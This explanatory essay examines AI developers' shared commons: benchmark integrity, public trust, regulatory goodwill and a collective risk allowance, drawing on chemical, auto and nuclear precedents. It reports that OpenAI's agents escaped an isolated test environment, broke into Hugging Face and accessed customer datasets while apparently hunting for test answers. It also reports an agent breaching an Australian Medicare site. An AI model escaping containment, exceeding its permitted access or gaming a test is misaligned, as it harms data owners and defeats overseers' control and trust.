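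Public tests are the part of the information ecosystem that comes closest to a commons that AI developers themselves share and wear down. Developers need trustworthy tests to attract customers and to find out whether their own work has succeeded. But they also have a strong motive to look good on public rankings, and this competition can degrade a ranking even if no questions leak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good models take a test that involves some luck, the best score will overstate how good they are. A company that publishes only that score gains on its rivals until they do the same, and then the ranking is less informative for all of them.

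### Was the damage already done?

Many people think AI is making information better and easier to get. A chatbot answers at once, in the reader's own language, and can take follow-up questions. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60 percent of American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they read AI summaries in search results. AP-NORC found that 46 percent expect AI to make complicated information easier to understand. On this view, Stack Overflow gets fewer questions partly because fewer programmers are stuck. Henner thinks Wikipedia's content probably reaches more people than ever, through search engines and AI assistants that its editors don't control.

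These benefits are real, but a fishing fleet can also bring in large catches while it depletes a fishery. Whether the benefits can last depends on how far AI can replace the writing it displaces. A model that can run code may work out why a program fails without needing a forum, but it can't observe a town council meeting that no reporter attended.

Henner also argues that Wikipedia's troubles began long before chatbots. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of internet users rose by 83 percent while page views across Wikimedia's sites fell by 9 percent. Henner blames a generation that reads in fragments on a phone, and says AI sped up the decline but didn't cause it. Search engines had been displaying facts from Wikipedia on their own pages for years, and Stack Overflow had lost almost half its weekly posts before ChatGPT existed.

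This history accounts for much of the total decline. According to figures Henner cites from the analytics company Similarweb, monthly visits to Wikipedia fell 23 percent between 2022 and 2025, far more than the 5 percent that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute to AI Overviews in 2024. But social media and phones had also reached Germany, France and the sites that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used for comparison, so the extra losses on English Wikipedia and Stack Overflow are good evidence that AI also did some damage.

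### What competition adds

ChatGPT had few serious rivals during the six months when Stack Overflow lost so many posts, so one popular product was enough to cause the decline. Similarly, Google had about 90 percent of the world's search market when it introduced AI Overviews. ChatGPT's success may have led Google to introduce them sooner, but a company with no rivals would also have wanted to answer its users' questions itself.

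Competition can discourage AI developers from paying to maintain the public sites they train on. Suppose that spending $10 million a year on a site would make the models trained on it worth $30 million a year more. A sole developer would pay. If five equal rivals share the benefit, each gains only $6 million, so none of them will pay alone. A license that shuts out companies that don't pay can restore the incentive, but then the site's writing is no longer open to everyone.

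Rivalry also made AI writing cheaper, through free chatbots and open-weight models. This probably added to the large number of machine-written pages, though nobody has measured by how much. But competition helps website owners in one respect. A newspaper that dislikes one AI company's offer can sell to another. If there were only one developer, it could offer the newspaper very little.

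## Public trust in AI companies

If one AI company causes a disaster, people may come to distrust all of them. The companies would then share a reputation commons, which any of them could damage for the rest. Barnett and King say such a commons requires that outsiders can't judge each firm separately from its rivals. They build on the economist Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputations. Tirole argued that when people can't see clearly what each member of a group does, they judge each member partly by what the others have done, so newcomers can suffer for mistakes made before they joined.

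### What a chemical accident costs other firms

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers soon became wary of American chemical companies that had no connection with the plant. A vice president of Dow Chemical later said the industry had learned from the disaster that an accident at one company would hurt all the others, however good their safety records were.

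Barnett and King used share prices to measure this effect. They found 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal as too extreme. For each accident, they calculated how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations moved over the next five days, beyond what the whole stock market's movement would predict. The sample had 735 firms and 30,751 pairings of a firm with an accident.

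An average accident, which injured three or four workers, cut the share price of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent before Bhopal and about 1.1 percent after it. The loss became negligible after the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in late 1989. The program began with public outreach. Member firms gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising.

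The firm that had the accident lost about 1.4 percent on average. If an industry has ten firms of equal value, and an accident costs the firm at fault 1.4 percent and each of the others 1.1 percent, the firm at fault bears only about an eighth of the total loss. That puts a careless firm in much the same position as Hardin's herdsman. The estimate is rough, because the 1.4 percent is an average over all 21 years and the 1.1 percent covers only the years just after Bhopal.

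The sample is effectively smaller than its 30,751 observations, since hundreds of firms were reacting to the same 92 events. Only about 4 percent of the observations date from before Bhopal, so the 0.3 percent figure probably rests on a few accidents. The recovery is better supported. Barnett and King checked whether investors had forgotten Bhopal and found that the time since the disaster did not significantly predict the losses.

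### A better reputation without cleaner plants

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care had changed how its members ran their plants. They collected reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 American facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and more slowly in some of the statistical models. Members set their own targets, no outsider had to check their progress, and the association had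 not expelled anyone for falling short.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but that can't easily explain why its reputation recovered. Barnett and King found the recovery in how investors reacted to accidents at member firms. These accidents now hurt the rest of the industry less, even though members were cleaning up no faster than other firms.

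An industry's reputation can therefore recover even if its conduct doesn't improve to match. King and Lenox contrast a trade association with a fishermen's union, which can't help its members by changing what people think about the fish. However, King and Lenox measured routine pollution, and Responsible Care may have made accidents rarer or less dangerous, which emissions data would miss.

### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

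The chemical accidents moved share prices by around 1 percent, but a scandal can cost a company's rivals much more. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich et al., 2019) estimates that the scandal reduced American buyers' valuation of other German manufacturers' cars by $2,057 on average and those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6 percent.

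In an earlier version of the study, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to these brands, but the damage to the brands' own reputations outweighed the gain. Buyers also turned away from diesel cars in general, which added to the loss.

The case also shows that outsiders decide who belongs to a reputation commons. BMW could not control whether Americans saw it as a luxury brand or as another German carmaker. Similarly, a scandal at a Chinese AI developer might hurt only other Chinese developers, or every company that sells a chatbot, or anything people call AI.

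### Do people judge all AI systems by one?

Several experiments suggest that people generalize readily from one AI system to others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two, both with analysis plans registered in advance. In the first, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted coworkers' work. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did the job. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to behave immorally, and how likely chatbots or human assistants in general were to do so.

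The bad chatbot raised the average rating for all chatbots from 2.74 to 3.93. The bad human raised the average rating for all human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about AIs in general and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 when the story described Ezal as an AI, but barely changed the rating for humans, from 4.05 to 4.15, when the story described Ezal as a human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see humans as varied but AIs as much alike.

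Other researchers have found the same pattern with errors. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Chiara Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in running government welfare programs. Reading about an AI's mistake made people doubt other AIs more than reading about a human's mistake made people doubt other humans. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, seemingly because participants thought AI was inflexible and couldn't learn from its errors.

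One study of experts found no such effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which 13 experienced US fighter pilots monitored four drones at a time in a realistic simulator. In four of the six scenarios, one drone made errors, but the pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and lead researcher Joseph Lyons said others would need to replicate it. Still, the result fits Tirole's theory, because the pilots could watch each drone and did not need to judge it by the others.

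People who use a chatbot can see whether it answers well, but not whether the company tested it for dangerous abilities or keeps control of its agents. Many people have also never used most companies' products. In February 2026, 44 percent of American adults used ChatGPT and 6 percent used Anthropic's Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). If OpenAI had a serious accident, most Americans would have little direct knowledge for judging Anthropic separately.

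But all these experiments compare AI systems rather than companies. People might think all AIs are alike and still blame only the company whose product failed. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports on a CNBC poll in which people aged 18 to 34 trusted some of nine named technology leaders more than others on AI, which is some evidence that people distinguish between those in charge. The experiments also had participants read invented stories and answer immediately, so the effect might fade within days.

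Share prices could provide a more direct test, as they did for the chemical industry. But some leading AI developers have been privately owned, and Google's share price depends on many businesses besides AI. So the evidence makes a reputation commons in AI likely, but it doesn't show how much one company's failure harms the others.

### Has trust fallen?

Polls are the obvious way to measure the stock of public trust. Pew has asked Americans twice how much confidence they have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly:

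| Answer | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8% | 8% |
| Some | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much | 39% | 38% |
| None | 20% | 21% |
| Not sure | 8% | 6% |

In both surveys, 59 percent had little or no confidence. Confidence was low, but it did not fall over the 18 months, even as people saw much more of the technology. The share who said they had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 to 44 percent, and the share who said they interacted with AI several times a day or more rose from 27 to 36 percent.

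The surveys were large enough to detect a fairly small change. The February survey had 5,119 participants and a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Between the two surveys, the share with little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 to 67 percent.

Both surveys took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that alarmed legislators and might have alarmed the public too. Polls from the autumn measure the public's reaction only indirectly. In an AP-NORC survey from September, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same survey, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders,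 2026, Associated Press).

In February, 63 percent of Pew's participants had said AI was moving "too quickly" and 16 percent had chosen "not sure", whereas nearly all of AP-NORC's participants picked one of the three speeds. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75 percent in Pew's survey and about 65 percent in AP-NORC's. The surveys also worded the question differently, so comparing them can't show whether concern rose, fell or stayed the same. In any case, someone can trust AI companies and still want them to slow down.

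*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that about three in five people in Britain had a negative view of AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that few Americans trust those leaders to act in the public's best interests. These findings describe public opinion in autumn 2026 and don't show whether it was changing.

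The clearest report of declining trust is TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* (August 2026). It describes a survey in which young people had become more pessimistic about AI and were suspicious of its leading figures. Nearly half expected AI to harm their careers, but that worry may have little to do with whether AI companies behave responsibly.

The polls therefore don't support the claim that competition is depleting public trust in AI companies, but they don't rule it out. Pew's first survey came almost two years after ChatGPT's release, so trust may already have fallen by then. Trust could also be steady at a depleted level, just as the stock in the fishery model can hold steady at 20 as well as at 60. New scandals might be destroying trust about as fast as useful products build it. Pew could learn more by asking its question again. If the share with little or no confidence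 had risen by more than about three points since February, the change would probably not be due to chance.

### What the companies lose, and what competition adds

Distrust also hurts AI companies. About half of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026. When Pew asked these non-users for their major reasons, 45 percent (about 23 percent of all adults) said they didn't trust chatbots to give accurate information, and 54 percent (about 28 percent of all adults) cited concern about how their personal information would be used. These two groups overlap. The most common major reason, at 60 percent, was a lack of interest. The market has grown despite low trust. In August 2024, 33 percent of adults had ever used a chatbot, compared with 49 percent who said they used one in February 2026.

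The loss can last for years. After Bhopal, it took more than five years before an accident at one chemical firm no longer hurt the others. When Barnett and King published their study in 2008, US regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

A sole AI company would bear all the damage an accident did to the industry's reputation, so it would have a stronger reason to prevent one than any of several rivals would. Competition also rewards companies for releasing products before they have finished testing them. Both effects should make accidents more likely when there are many companies and the public can't tell them apart.

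But much of the public's unease would exist even if there were only one AI developer. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He would have the same worry if only one company made the software. Many people would also distrust a company that controlled all advanced AI, because they would have no alternative to it.

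Competition can protect trust if the public can judge each company separately. Customers can then leave a careless company for a careful one, so the careless company bears the consequences of its own mistakes. Outside audits might make such judgments possible, but a company's own assurances probably won't, since careless companies can offer them too. So the number of AI companies matters less than what outsiders can find out about each one.

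### Is it bad for the public to lose trust?

Trust is what people believe about a company, and trustworthiness is whether the company deserves it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, rather than to trust more. On this view, if the public finds out that an AI company has been cutting corners, the loss of trust harms the company but not the public, which has corrected a mistake.

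Even distrust that spreads to other companies may be justified. Rivals often use similar methods under similar pressures, so a failure at one is some evidence about the others. American buyers who became suspicious of Mercedes-Benz after the Volkswagen scandal had reason to be. In 2020, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, Daimler, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle US claims that its diesel vehicles had cheated emissions tests too.

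AI companies can preserve public trust by hiding accidents, which leaves the public worse off than if trust had fallen. A shared reputation differs in this way from a fishery, where any measure that leaves more fish in the sea helps everyone who depends on it. An agreement among AI companies to protect their shared reputation could be an agreement to hide accidents.

The public loses when it distrusts companies that deserve its trust. People may turn down a medical tool that works, or ignore a developer's warning to stop using a faulty product. Distrusting all companies equally also weakens the reward for being careful, since careful companies lose customers along with careless ones.

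Openness can correct exaggerated fears as well as misplaced confidence. Barnett and King quote a city manager who toured an Exxon chemical plant under Responsible Care and said he hadn't realized how many safety precautions the plant took. He still expected accidents, but he was less afraid. If investors had overreacted after Bhopal, such outreach may have brought their beliefs closer to the truth, even though the plants were cleaning up no faster.

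A poll records only what people believe, so it can't show whether a change in trust is good or bad. The 59 percent of Americans with little or no confidence in AI companies may be too cynical, or the other 41 percent may be too generous. To find out, someone would have to compare their opinions with how each company behaves.

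## The goodwill of governments

Governments, like the public, have to decide how much to believe AI companies, but governments can also act on their doubts by passing laws. Regulatory goodwill is the willingness of legislators, regulators and local authorities to rely on a company's word and give it discretion. A company benefits from this goodwill when an agency accepts its safety report without sending inspectors, or when a county approves its data center under the same rules as a warehouse.

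Whether companies share this goodwill depends on how a government responds when one of them makes a mistake. If it imposes new rules on the whole industry, a careless company's mistake also burdens careful ones, and goodwill is a commons. If it sues or fines only the company at fault, each company's goodwill is separate.

A company has less reason to spend money on precautions when its competitors share the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a careless experiment by one of five AI developers leads to rules that cost each of them $20 million. That developer bears only $20 million of the $100 million total, so it wouldn't have spent $30 million to prevent the accident, even though doing so would have saved the industry a net $70 million. If it had instead faced a $100 million fine alone, it would have had reason to spend the $30 million.

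Governments often treat all the companies in an industry alike, even though they can demand documents and question staff under oath, which should make it easier for them than for the public to tell companies apart. Barnett and King explain that a common policy is easier to administer and leaves less room for corruption, and that officials sometimes can't find out who was responsible. The US government couldn't tell which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup.

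### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon had the operators of similar reactors shut them down for changes, and it later imposed new requirements on every nuclear plant in the country. Investors reacted just as broadly. Barnett and King cite a study that found that the combined value of electric utilities' shares fell.

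The operators concluded that an accident at any plant could hurt them all. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The operators set up INPO before the end of 1979 to inspect one another.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch the operators work, review maintenance and training, and compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere. The team reports to the utility's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages plant staff to be candid but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

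INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant, so it relies on pride and financial pressure. At a yearly conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, chief executives attend a closed session where they are ranked from best to worst. The industry's mutual insurer also charges more to cover plants with poor grades.

The regulator can also close a plant that ignores INPO's advice. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO sent the utility a damning assessment, and two of the utility's top executives soon left. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, initially had no comparable threat behind it.

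Writers disagree about how much credit INPO deserves for making plants safer. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the institute, Rees treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protesters who opposed new plants and learned enough engineering and law to identify each plant's faults. Federal rules and enforcement also tightened after the accident, so INPO's own effect is hard to isolate.

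AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. In 1979, most American utilities had a monopoly in their own region, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. An AI company that let in a rival's engineers might reveal its next product to them.

### How governments responded in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 tested whether governments would blame one AI company or all of them. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. California alleged in its complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test.

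The other incident took place in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. The company emailed the responsible agency on September 10, at an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email.

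The main official responses of 2026 differ in whom they affect:

| Response | Who bears it | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Demand for answers by 15 states | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Pentagon's supply-chain designation | Anthropic | A dispute over military use of its model |
| Australia's planned safety rules | All developers of the most advanced AI who operate there | The Medicare breach, on top of earlier plans |
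| Pauses on data centers | Anyone who wants to build one | Power prices, water, noise and other local costs |

The type of institution explains much of this pattern. Prosecutors and purchasing officials deal with particular companies, whereas legislatures and councils mostly write general rules. The US Constitution forbids legislatures from punishing a named party by statute. A company's goodwill with a prosecutor is therefore mostly its own, but it shares the goodwill of lawmakers with its competitors.

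### Action against one company

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights the community shares. According to Xinhua, he claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, while publicly disclosing only 27. He wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. Earlier, a coalition of 15 states had demanded answers from OpenAI alone (City & State PA, 2026).

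In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. If he is right, the obvious remedy is a rule for every lab, which would also burden OpenAI's rivals. A company at fault therefore has a reason to present its failure as the industry's, and its rivals have a reason to deny that it is. The suit could affect the rivals anyway, since a court that treats unsafe testing as a public nuisance would create a precedent for suing other developers.

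Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over limits on military use of the company's model, Claude, not over an accident. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September.

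This loss fell mostly on Anthropic, and rivals could compete for the work it lost. Competition also made the punishment easier to impose, because a government with only one AI supplier could hardly drop it. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Other developers can influence their models too, so officials could later use the same argument against them.

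### Rules for everyone

Australia's response is the closest to what the nuclear operators feared. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator to enforce safety standards on every company that wants to offer the most advanced AI there. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026) describes the plan as a response to OpenAI's breach. Companies would have to control security throughout a model's life and notify the government quickly of incidents. They would also have to allow independent checks of their models or face penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct.

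Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor, so a fairly small incident at one company seems to have reduced the freedom of all its rivals. But OpenAI's breach wasn't the only cause. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) shows that in July, before the government knew of the breach, he was already launching an office to coordinate national AI standards on issues like energy, copyright and work. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions hacking incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. The Medicare breach probably made the planned rules stricter on security and reporting, but Australia would have regulated AI without it.

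Australia's data center approvals may provide a clearer test. When the breach became public, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a large project awaiting approval, in different states. *Australia steps up response to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites experts who said planners might now give more weight to whether a company benefits the community. If planners hold Anthropic's project to a higher standard because of what OpenAI's agent did, the two companies clearly share goodwill.

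In the United States, local opposition to data centers already affects the whole industry. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Edmond, Oklahoma, has extended its pause until June 2027 and won't accept applications to build, expand or operate a data center, whoever the owner is. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers by November 4 and chose tighter control in 46. These measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organized, so the results exaggerate how united the country is.

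The November midterms brought many critics of data centers into office. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or pauses, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). In Wisconsin, Democrat David Crowley at first opposed any pause, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Support for the harshest measures differed by party. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 23 percent of the Democrats elected to Congress backed bans or pauses, compared with 3 percent of the Republicans. Data centers weren't among the top issues for most voters.

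The goodwill of local governments resembles Hardin's pasture, because a company that forces through an unpopular project gets all the benefit of its data center, while every later builder faces a more hostile council. Developers competing for sites can increase this hostility when they apply in several places at once and alarm communities where they never build. But ranchers worried about water would object to the same number of data centers if one company owned them all, because they are mainly responding to what the buildings use rather than to any company's record.

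### Does one company's lobbying hurt the others?

AI companies spend money to win governments' goodwill, or to limit what governments can do if that goodwill is missing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* article. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms.

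The largest of these groups, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Much of its money came from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) writes that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

One target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost his primary in June but said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, AI super PACs were changing tactics amid a backlash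 from both parties.

Most of the Republicans that AI super PACs supported in November lost. Public First, which favors regulation and has received money from Anthropic, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Even a group that Anthropic has funded attributed these efforts to the whole industry. If legislators do the same, Leading the Future has used up goodwill that Anthropic needs.

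The evidence for that is still weak. Republicans lost in many places in 2026, so these defeats don't show that voters were punishing AI money. Legislators also follow campaign finance closely and can tell that Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors want different laws. And if a campaign does block a state law, developers that gave nothing also avoid the cost of complying, so rivals share the benefits as well as any backlash. Interviews with legislators could show whether one company's campaign made them less willing to believe another.

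### Should the public want companies to keep this goodwill?

Government goodwill spares companies inspections, delays and lawsuits, but it doesn't necessarily benefit the public. If Australia stops relying on AI companies to report breaches voluntarily, OpenAI and its rivals lose some freedom, and Australians may be safer. On this view, officials who grow suspicious after a break-in are doing their job, and calling their loss of goodwill the depletion of a resource takes the companies' side.

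This objection is largely right, and it means governments shouldn't try to preserve goodwill for its own sake. They should ask whether losing it has left people worse off. Companies can keep both goodwill and public trust by hiding incidents. If Bonta's figures are correct, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of the incidents it admitted to investigators. Fear of losing goodwill can also be useful, as when it led nuclear operators to inspect one another.

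But the public can also lose when officials stop trusting companies. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its own records and reported it, though late. A company that expects prosecution for whatever it finds may search less carefully, and a duty to report covers only what the company finds. Blanket rules can also backfire, since a town that bans every data center gives builders no reason to use less water.

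Officials also do not always withdraw goodwill to protect the public. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation of Anthropic, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic had lost the government's goodwill by asking for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, a request that many people would consider a reason to trust the company more.

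## The margin of safety as a shared allowance of risk

The incidents of 2026 worried governments partly because a worse one might follow. Some safety researchers think the shared resource is the limited amount of such risk that society could tolerate. On this view, a developer that endangers everyone uses up part of that amount and leaves less for its rivals. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, that scholars usually examine one company's procedures at a time, but "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively".

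A risk allowance is the largest total probability of catastrophe that a society decides to accept over a period. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a similar risk budget for a single company, which the company may allocate among different abilities. For example, a company that wanted better coding models could assign more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks. A shared allowance would cover all companies together.

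### Five developers and a 10 percent limit

If five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all five get through a year safely is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 percent, which leaves a 4.9 percent chance of catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance of safety falls to 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 39.5 percent.

If society accepts at most 10 percent over the decade, the yearly risk p that each developer may run has to satisfy

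(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.9

This gives a p of about 0.21 percent, so each developer has to cut its risk by almost four-fifths.

Each developer's share of the allowance is easier to calculate with hazards than with probabilities, because hazards add up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) defines the hazard as the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so an allowance of 10 percent is a stock of about 0.105 units of hazard. Each developer in the example uses about 0.01 units a year, so the five use up the decade's allowance in just over two years. If one of them ran a risk of 1 percent a year for the whole decade, it would use 95 percent of the allowance, and the other four could each run a risk of only about 0.012 percent a year.

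Gan separates the risk of running a model, which accumulates every month, from the risk of creating a stronger one, which comes with each advance. A developer that stops training new models therefore still uses up the allowance while its existing models are running. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if the developer uses the extra time to make its systems safer.

### Why rivalry depends on the limit

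Without a limit on total risk, one developer's risk-taking doesn't reduce how much risk the others can take. Each can still run a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe every year. The added danger to everyone is a serious externality, but it doesn't deprive other developers of a resource. Each developer who joins at that level of risk also adds slightly less to the total than the one before. When four are already running 1 percent each, a fifth adds only 0.96 percentage points, because one of the other four might have caused the catastrophe anyway.

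Climate policy has similarly turned a shared harm into a limited allowance. The University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster* describes the remaining carbon budget as the carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below 1.5°C. It stood at 130 billion tonnes at the start of 2026. People emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*, and at that rate the budget would last about three years. Staying within it gives only a 50 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. The budget is smaller if people want better odds and larger if they accept 2°C of warming.

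The atmosphere can hold far more carbon dioxide than the carbon budget allows. But once governments have chosen a temperature limit and the odds of staying within it, every tonne that one country emits leaves a tonne less for the rest. Under a risk allowance, the risk that one AI developer takes would likewise leave less for the others.

This helps explain why other writers classify safety differently. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, treats safety as something people can enjoy without leaving less for others, though it adds that the computing power, funding and talent that safety work needs are rivalrous. One person's protection from catastrophe does take nothing from anyone else's, but a limit on total risk makes permission to endanger people rivalrous.

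### Nobody has agreed on a limit

Some dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone build a weapon, rather than for how likely it is to cause harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of the severity and probability of harm.

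It is also unclear who should choose the number. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but the right levels remained unclear. The example's 10 percent per decade would be lenient. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

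The companies could agree on a limit themselves, since a catastrophe would ruin them too. But each has a reason to exceed its share, as the rivals do in the fishery model, and in the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) the shared danger deters nobody. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

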